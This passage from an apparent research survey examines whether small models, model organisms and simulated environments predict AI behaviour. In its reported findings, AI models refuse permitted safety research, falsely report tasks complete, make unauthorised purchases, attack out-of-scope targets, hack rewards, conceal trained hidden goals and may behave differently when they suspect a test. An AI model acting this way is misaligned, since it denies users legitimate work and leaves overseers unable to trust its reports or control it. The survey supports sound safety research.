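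| Benchmark | Forecast error for a 13-billion-parameter model, usual score | Same, bits per byte | Decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, usual score | Same, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 7.6% | 27.8% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.6% | 5.9% | 46.0% | 76.7% |
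| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 11.9% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 2.3% | 0.4% | 77.0% | 83.7% |

With the usual score, the small models were no better than a coin toss at choosing data for mathematics, because they could solve hardly any of the problems. Bits per byte still showed which of them were closer to the right answers. But Heineman and colleagues' definition uses bits per byte to rank both the small and the large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that small models predict which large model will assign higher probability to the correct answers. The ranking by problems solved could be different, which is a question of construct validity.

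Magnusson and colleagues made the more demanding comparison, using small models' probabilities to predict large models' accuracy. They still got more than 80% of decisions right on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost unpredictable until they used partly trained versions of the large models.

### When a different setting reverses the result

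The best choice of data can also depend on training settings such as the learning rate. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a collection of web text, and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. DCLM gave the better model at one common learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the result.

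They explain this by approximating a single training step, which changes the loss by about −*g*η + ½*h*η², where η is the learning rate, *g* measures how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and *h* measures how much stepping too far raises the loss. Suppose dataset 1 has *g* = 1 and *h* = 10, and dataset 2 has *g* = 0.8 and *h* = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, dataset 1 lowers the loss by 0.0095 and dataset 2 by 0.0078. With a learning rate of 0.1, dataset 1 lowers it by 0.05 and dataset 2 by 0.06.

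The team that trains the large model will tune the settings to whichever dataset it receives, whereas many researchers train every small model with the same settings because that seems fair. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate, at which *g* determines the order. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between small models and individually tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. Small models trained this way perform much worse than normal ones and resemble the large model less, but they are better for ranking datasets. The proof that the method preserves the ranking covers only a simplified kind of network, so whether it works for language models above 1 billion parameters is still an empirical question.

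The effect of changing the training algorithm can also reverse from one project to another. Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters, came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and developers later used it in models as large as Kimi K2. But *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of Muon that mostly helped in other small-model projects but made Nanochat, a model with 149 million parameters, worse. A statistical forecast based on similar experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, but performance worsened by 0.036. Nanochat already used Muon, so the variant replaced a better method there than it had in the other projects. A language model given a description of the set-up but no experimental records predicted that performance would worsen by 0.035.

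Simplified experiments can mislead even when they use the large model itself. König and colleagues give the example of privacy studies that fine-tune a finished model on private data, often training on each text several times. In pretraining, a model typically trains on a text once and may soon forget it, so these studies tend to overestimate how much private data a model will reveal.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

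In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these losses for the evaluation organisation METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

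Extending the earlier line would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 over the next nine months, while the later rate gives almost 0.12. This gap doesn't mean a scaling law failed, because a scaling law predicts loss from compute for one training recipe. The trend here relates loss to the date, so it also depends on how much compute OpenAI used and how often it improved its recipe. A law fitted to a 2024 recipe could be correct for every larger run with that recipe and still not apply to a model trained with a better one.

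The record is evidence against using an old recipe to predict what later models will achieve. If the recipe stays the same and compute grows by a constant factor each year, the formula predicts a smaller fall in loss each year. The recorded losses did not follow this pattern, so either compute grew much faster than before or the recipe improved. We cannot tell from the losses and dates alone how much each contributed.

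The slow years may have been unusual. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with compute that had become available in the meantime. This fits the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. If gw is right, the fast rate partly reflects catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models.

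Models can also improve without a lower pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rises about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier.

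The reverse mismatch also occurs. The 2026 break in OpenAI's losses does not appear in the broad capability indexes. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Simulations of AI progress

Some forecasters model AI development as a whole with a few equations. The best-known examples come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group assumes that AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, which speeds up the development of better systems. Its models usually start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

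The choice of growth curve can matter more than the data. In one curve from the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings will take less than 45 months in total. The table shows how long the time horizon takes to reach about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
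|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 77 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 104 months | 41 months |

With the accelerating curve, a model that can do only one-second tasks reaches the goal just ten months after one that can do one-hour tasks. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal varied the forecast's starting values and objected that the result barely changed. Forecasters can have good reasons to expect acceleration, but those reasons must then justify the forecast, because the current time horizon has little effect on it.

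Data can help choose between curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well each predicts results the researchers held back, and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. This tests the curves only within the period the data cover, where an accelerating curve and two straight lines with a break between them may look alike, even though their forecasts for five years ahead can be very different.

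The other main assumption is how much AI research speeds itself up. In a simple model, suppose that as the efficiency of AI software, *S*, improves, research effort grows in proportion to *S*^λ, while further improvements become harder to find in proportion to *S*^β. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), so a modest error in either exponent can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. For example, a tenfold improvement in software makes progress about 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.2 higher than β, but slows it to about 0.6 times its former rate if λ is 0.2 lower.

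Researchers cannot yet measure these quantities well. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates of past software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Small experiments may not settle the matter, because some improvements help large models more. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which a technique saves 10% at one size and makes training four times as efficient with 100,000 times the compute. Part of the measured software progress would then come from growing compute, and that part would disappear in a simulation where only the software improves. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small if companies measure progress every few months, since compute changes little in that time.

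The same effect complicates a result from small training runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data made training 12.0 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If improvements to models help more at large sizes, the relative contributions could be different in frontier training runs.

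Simplifying a simulation is another way to test it. Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reduced the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and still got almost complete automation of AI research within about six years. This suggests that the larger model's detail isn't necessary for such a forecast. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because they share their central assumptions.

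Forecasts have a mixed record. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. Other forecasts have underestimated progress. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase a year. The slowdown had not started by then, though the forecast also allows for it to start in 2027.

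The commenter nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that such trends may not reflect a feedback loop. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, possibly because the two companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. A one-time change in training method would speed up progress without the continuing acceleration that the simulations assume.

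Errors in measuring time horizons affect such forecasts only modestly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress.

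### Forecasting rare behaviour

Small samples can also miss things that a model almost never does. If a developer tests 1,000 requests and sees no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion requests would produce three million dangerous answers. Predicting rare failures by counting them therefore requires a test nearly as large as the deployment.

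Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate how likely each request is to produce the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. For a specific harmful output, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to the output's tokens. They then track how the highest probability among the requests grows as they include more of them. The logarithm of this maximum approximately follows a power law, so they can extrapolate it as they would a loss.

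Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests produces the behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability is 10⁻² among 10,000 requests, 10⁻¹ among 100,000 and about 0.32 among a million. A developer who read one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, yet a million requests would probably include one that produces the behaviour about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts held up for up to a thousand times more requests than the researchers had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

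The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests users send after release. If users discover a new way to phrase a harmful request after release, the most dangerous requests will no longer follow the trend in the sample. Developers could also ask a model how often it would misbehave, but the answer is only useful if the model can predict its own behaviour.

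## Do models trained to misbehave resemble models that misbehave on their own?

Some misbehaviour is too rare to study in existing models, and some may appear only in future ones. Researchers therefore train a model to misbehave in these ways and study that model, which they call a model organism.

### Making a model organism

To make a model misbehave, researchers usually start with a finished chat model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset may contain conversations in which the assistant misbehaves, or invented news articles and reports that describe the misbehaviour indirectly. Another method, preference training, trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one that shows the misbehaviour.

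An organism with a hidden behaviour also needs to be trained not to confess it. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of organisms for testing detection tools, notes that a model that freely confesses is a poor substitute for one that conceals its aims. Researchers at Anthropic made an organism whose hidden goal was to please a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, by exploiting its biases. They kept 5 of the 51 biases out of the training data to test whether the organism had learned the general goal. They then generated questions designed to make it confess and trained it to resist them. In an earlier experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of human investigators discovered the hidden goal.

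Researchers use organisms for two purposes. One is to study the behaviour itself, such as how it spreads to new situations, which requires an organism that acquired the behaviour in roughly the way a real model would. The other is to test detection tools and countermeasures, which requires a model whose hidden behaviour the testers know. For these tests, how the model acquired the behaviour matters less, but the behaviour must be about as hard to find or remove as one that arose naturally.

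*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, suggests testing countermeasures on models trained to misbehave severely, since a method that works on an extreme case should also work on milder ones. Such models are a weaker test of detection tools, because extreme behaviour is easier to notice. A tool that finds it may still miss subtle behaviour, though a tool that misses it is unlikely to be much use.

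### Traces of narrow training

An organism can also be easy to detect because of how researchers trained it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, while others had learned to give harmful advice or hide a secret word.

Minder and colleagues ran each organism and the original model on the same unrelated web pages and averaged the differences between their internal states over the first few tokens. They then amplified this average and added it to the organism's internal states while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked an organism trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began promoting high-growth stocks.

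An AI agent that could see such results and send each organism five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the organisms identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The likely cause is that all the training examples share a theme. If every example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking no matter what the text is about. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the averaged difference from the organisms' internal states. This worsened predictions of the training data in all three models they tested and improved predictions of unrelated text in two of them.

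Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. A tool could therefore score well on narrowly trained model organisms but find nothing in a model that picked up a bad habit during broad training. Minder and colleagues could weaken the traces of narrow training by adding as little as one unrelated text for every ten training examples, but one model then learned the false facts less well.

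### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects detection when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were a belief in eight false facts about baking cakes (such as that the oven should be at 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in answers about military subjects.

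In six of their seven methods, Szablewski and colleagues trained a finished model on conversations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they blended the quirk into the preference training that OLMo's developers had used to make the finished model, with new or altered examples making up less than 2.5% of the data. For Gemma, they added a similar stage of their own. They also repeated some runs with reordered or newly generated data, which brought the total to 61 organisms.

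An organism that shows its quirk more often may be easier to detect for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the blended version's. For example, the OLMo organisms in the main submarine comparison mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of their answers to military questions, compared with 21% for the original model.

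Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. The teachers were either organisms or ordinary models given written instructions to show the quirk, and each student came from the other model family. The researchers again tried to match how often the quirk appeared.

One of their detection tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal states in words. A second language model, which did not know the quirk, read the descriptions and tried to guess it. The table shows how often it was right.

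| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, quirk blended into preference training | 10.8% |
| Distilled, all organism teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled, teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled, teacher trained on preference pairs afterwards | 6.0% |
| Distilled, teacher with blended quirk | 4.8% |

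These figures are somewhat inflated because Szablewski and colleagues read each model's internal states at two layers and kept the better result. An auditor who did not know the answer could not choose the layer that way.

Individual organisms differed even more. The logit lens converts a model's internal states into the words they make more likely. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between each OLMo submarine organism and the original model. Submarine-related words had an average total probability of 3% for the blended version and 69% for the version trained only on conversations. The two organisms mentioned submarines about equally often, so their behaviour gave no reason to expect this gap.

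Blending often hid the quirk better, probably because the quirk was a small part of what the model was learning. The blended version of every quirk was the hardest or nearly the hardest to detect with activation oracles and with the amplification method that Minder and colleagues used. The logit lens gave a different result for the Italian food quirk.

Distillation may work for another reason, though this is still a conjecture. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves its own traces, whereas a student learns the quirk only from a teacher's ordinary answers. Students of the instructed models were relatively easy to detect, although some also showed the quirk in unrelated answers, which complicates the comparison.

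Mixing in unrelated data made quirks harder to detect less reliably than Minder and colleagues' results suggested. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to detect in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. One reason may be that Szablewski and colleagues kept the frequency of the quirk constant, which can require more training. The OLMo cake organism trained on preference pairs needed about 13,500 examples to reach the target frequency with mixing and about 2,700 without it. Some of the weakening Minder and colleagues saw may have come from organisms learning the planted facts less thoroughly.

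The ranking of the methods also changed with the quirk, the base model and how Szablewski and colleagues generated the data. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences, although they checked this for only one quirk. A tool's success rate on one organism is therefore weak evidence about its success rate on another with the same quirk, let alone on a model with a natural fault.

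The tools' failures on these models may carry over to real systems better than their successes. The tools generally did worse without the original model for comparison, and auditors of a real system often have no clean version to compare it with. If a tool cannot find a planted quirk under those conditions, we have little reason to expect it to find a subtler natural one. But the models were small and the quirks harmless, and a larger model might represent something like deception in a way that is easier to read. Szablewski and colleagues warn in a summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* that even their blended organisms probably differ significantly from fully realistic ones.

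### Side effects of planting a behaviour

Training a behaviour into a model can change the model in other ways too. Arcadia Alignment tested model organisms from three public collections and found that most had less consistent preferences than the models they were trained from. Many also followed instructions less well, even when their scores on a general knowledge test had barely changed.

Some AuditBench organisms repeated their training data, which included documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. In one group of these organisms, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, so about 6% of all responses contained an unrelated mention. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, one organism answered that it was PRISM-4's communication style.

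One of AuditBench's developers replied that this group used an altered chat format and that the main results came from other organisms. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of general damage was weak, because a model trained to be humorous or poetic will naturally follow some instructions less precisely, but agreed that such obvious quirks are a problem for testing audits.

Detection tools can look better than they are when models leak their training data. A team that built a tool to find such leaks reported that an auditor using it had an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool evaluated so far. A model that became deceptive without anyone writing documents about its deception would have no such documents to leak.

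*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives further evidence that an organism's general quality affects audits. It describes medical organisms with planted biases about gender or race. The more often an organism's responses stated its bias, the more often an auditor who could only chat with it succeeded (a correlation of 0.79). Among the organisms with a gender bias, one of the tools that read internal states revealed less about those that kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). So damaged organisms may be easier to audit than the well-functioning models that companies release.

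### A toy result with an uncertain cause

When researchers use model organisms to study a behaviour, they also need to know which part of the training produced it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, show that an experiment can easily suggest the wrong cause. They started from Anthropic researchers' conclusion, drawn from training Claude, that a behaviour carries over to new situations better if the model also learns the reason for it.

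In their toy version, De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers in a box, using 150 arithmetic and algebra problems with boxed answers. After training, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question, such as requests for gift ideas. When they began every training answer with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%.

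Giving the reason raised the rate by 84 percentage points, but much of that increase may not depend on what the reason said. Replacing it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which does not mention boxes, still gave a rate of 62.5%, an increase of 52 points. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 44.5%.

De la Fuente and Conmy do not have an explanation. The model may have learned to start every answer with the fixed sentence and box whatever came after it, but then the irrelevant sentences should have worked about equally well, and they did not. The most effective irrelevant sentence may also have encouraged the model to treat every request as a problem with a formatted answer. Only stating the reason made the model box nearly every answer, so the content of the reason probably matters. But without the irrelevant sentences as a control, researchers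 would probably have credited the reason with the entire increase.

The "reason" in this experiment is also closer to a rule, because it does not explain why anyone would want boxed answers. De la Fuente and Conmy got similar results with fuller reasons for two other behaviours, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. But in the shutdown experiment, the comparison answers also contained practical arguments for keeping the model running, so it compared two kinds of reason rather than testing the effect of leaving reasons out.

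### What carried over to a larger model

De la Fuente and Conmy used Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to test two lessons from work on model organisms. The first is that training a model on another model's writing can damage its abilities, and that mixing in some of the trained model's own answers to ordinary questions limits the damage. The second is that later, harmless training can erase a planted behaviour. They did not test the lesson about reasons on a large model.

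De la Fuente and Conmy used a training set-up that Chloe Li and colleagues designed to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. The training data were about 10,000 answers in which Claude applied a philosophy of impermanence. De la Fuente and Conmy measured the model's ability with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and its misbehaviour as the average rate of murder and of smuggling out data in simulated scenarios.

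| Training | Science questions correct | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | about 2% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's own | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's own afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Both lessons carried over. Training on Claude's answers alone lowered the science score by 22 points, and mixing in Qwen's own answers from the start prevented nearly all of this loss. Training on Qwen's own answers afterwards also restored the score but brought the misbehaviour back. This last result came from a separate run, so the exact difference is uncertain. When Claude also wrote the answers to the ordinary questions, the science score was only 39%, which suggests that the benefit depends on who wrote the answers, not just on the questions being ordinary.

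In another test, de la Fuente and Conmy gave further harmless training to two models that Li and colleagues had released. One lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour. The other, which had also been trained on documents about the philosophy before being trained on Claude's answers, lost at most 39%. They ran this test only once per model.

The results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. They also depend on how one measures ability. In the small animal-welfare models, training on another model's writing clearly lowered the GPQA score but had no clear effect on scores on a general knowledge test.

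A planted behaviour can be easy to erase, which is a problem for anyone who uses model organisms to test safety training. If ordinary training on unrelated questions would also have removed the behaviour, its disappearance is poor evidence that the safety training would remove a more deeply rooted one. Researchers can check for this by giving a copy of the organism the same amount of unrelated training instead.

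### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Reward hacking can cause misbehaviour that no one deliberately trained into the model. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score in training, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of calculating them. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward hacking in production training had led to broader misalignment.

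*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect. The model's misalignment scores rose clearly when it began to hack its reward, but not in training runs where it never learned to hack. Organisms show a comparable pattern called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, also starts to behave badly on other subjects. Organisms therefore seem to capture one important possibility, that a narrow fault can spread.

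The two patterns may still arise differently. A fine-tuned organism copies finished examples of bad behaviour, while a reward hacker finds the behaviour by trial and error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a gradual development in which a model first exploits one flaw, then learns a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards, and in some cases begins to adapt its behaviour to the evaluator. An organism trained on examples of the last stage may never have gone through the earlier ones, so it could mislead developers about when to intervene.

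Shallow Beliefs also shows that a planted belief may not have the effect researchers expect. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that learned to hack behaved about as well elsewhere as models that never hacked. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on invented documents to make it believe that hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief much more often than the original model did, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, but the misalignment still spread. Someone who tested the belief only by questioning the model would probably have concluded that the planting had worked.

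Natural cases are harder to use for testing, however. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) relies on model organisms because researchers studying natural cases often do not know the truth about the model and struggle to control other influences. If a tool reports a hidden goal in an ordinary model, there may be no way to check whether the report is right.

One of the organisms in that study is a compromise between planted and spontaneous misbehaviour. The researchers trained it only on conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed, then tested whether it would also agree with users who were wrong. They had planted a habit of agreement, but any sycophancy that resulted was a side effect. This approach lets researchers know the cause without writing examples of the misbehaviour itself.

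Some people who have built model organisms doubt that the results carry over to other systems. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a project to build a varied set of deceptive models and test whether tools that read internal states could detect the deception. The project's organiser concluded that the models were too simple for the results to apply even to the best existing systems.

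On the other hand, a problem that will appear only in more capable models has no natural examples yet. For instance, an auditor can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first few words of its answer. This may work only because current models do not recognize the technique. Researchers can test that by training a model organism to recognize it, and their result may be the opposite of what a study of unmodified models would find.

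Such an organism is useful for the narrow purpose its designers had in mind, testing whether the technique still works on a model that expects it. They have less reason to expect any other unusual traits they notice to appear in future models, because those traits may be side effects of how they trained the organism.

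## Does behaviour in a simulated environment predict behaviour in use?

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and simulate its surroundings. For example, they place the finished model in an invented company, with simulated tools and another model playing its colleagues, and record what it does. This avoids the side effects of special training, but the model may still act differently in real use.

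### One environment can fit several strategies

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned a reward only for collecting the coin, but they could do this either by looking for it or by going to the end of the level. When the coin was in a random place instead, the agents often missed it and went to the end anyway.

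A success rate can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and still collected it in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

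Training on so many levels did not help, because both strategies worked in all of them. A test can separate two strategies only if they are likely to produce different results. Suppose an agent that looks for the coin collects a moved coin 95% of the time, and one that just runs to the end collects it 55% of the time. If an agent collects the coin, the odds that it was looking for the coin rise by a factor of 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. If it misses, those odds fall by a factor of 0.45/0.05, or 9. With the coin at the end, both agents do equally well, so no number of successes changes the odds. Putting the coin on a ledge the runner never touches would make a better test.

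Varying the right feature during training can also fix the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later collect them anywhere in the level.

A language model might always follow the rules, or it might follow them only when someone may be checking. These two strategies lead to the same behaviour in every test that the model recognises as a test. Researchers also have to think of a rival strategy before they can design a test to reveal it.

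### What the environment has to preserve

A claim about an agent's behaviour transfers from a simulated environment to real use only if the simulation preserves the agent's options, its information, the stakes as it sees them, the length of the task and the responses of other parties, at least as far as they affect that behaviour.

Petri, open-source software from Anthropic, uses one language model to simulate the environment of another, the agent being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report that without enough guidance, the simulating model can generate suspiciously convenient tools. If no real workplace would offer such a tool, whether the agent uses it is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

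Missing information can change the result just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. These tests left out a policy that users' agents normally receive, which tells them when to ask for approval. With the policy included, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Leaving it out more than doubled Sol's rate and made it 5.5 times Astra's instead of 2.7 times.

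An agent may also treat the stakes as lower in a simulation than in use. The same card reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets on the internet that were not part of the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were fake, and the Institute does not yet know how far Astra's suspicion that they were fake influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

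A test that ends with a model's first response can miss a later change in behaviour. In some of Souly and colleagues' scenarios, models effectively refused a task by reporting it complete without attempting it, but sometimes did the work after two or three automatic reminders.

Simulated users can behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 language models that imitate users. The simulated users made the tasks easier, which raised the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were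 on moderately difficult tasks and worse on challenging ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

The Institute, which is part of the British government, wanted to know whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and three released models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They built each scenario from four choices:

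- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics;
- the activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments;
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model;
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

To make the environment realistic, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and copied the agent's tools and the way it manages context. They ran the scenarios in Petri, with Sonnet 4.5 playing the users and producing the tools' responses. Sonnet 4.5 could also rewind a conversation and try another approach if the assistant refused or became suspicious.

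An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample and judged them all to be false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, however, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. The researchers encountered similar refusals twice in their own work, once when Sonnet 4.5 declined to reformat descriptions of these scenarios. Such refusals therefore also happen in real use, but two anecdotes do not give a rate to compare with the simulation.

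Souly and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the simulation from real use. They collected records of the Institute's staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, had a language model summarise each record as a task, and ran the same tasks in the simulated environment. Any difference between these two sets should come mainly from the environment, whereas the sabotage scenarios also differ from the real records in their tasks. They then showed models two records and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also loaded a single record as if it were the model's own conversation and asked the model whether it was an evaluation.

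On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated record, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models tested this way rated the sabotage scenarios as more like an evaluation than the real records, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. The simulation was therefore convincing for ordinary work but not for the scenarios that produced the main result.

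Souly and colleagues reply that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet give models such high-stakes tasks. If a company did, the task would make the model suspicious there too, so the test would still represent real use. This argument is reasonable for the first few such tasks. A model that did this kind of work every day, and could see records of earlier work, might have less reason for suspicion than in the test.

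The discrimination test measures how well a model can compare or classify records when asked, but not whether it would consider the question without being asked, or act differently if it did. A score near 50% does not prove that the records are indistinguishable, because the prompts gave no hints about what to look for and a model might do better with hints. A score far below 50% would show that the model can detect a difference, since reversing its answers would make it mostly right. The real records all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records it had produced itself, so differences in style between models may also have affected the scores.

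Souly and colleagues also had no observed rate of sabotage in real research to compare with their result. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

### Replaying real conversations

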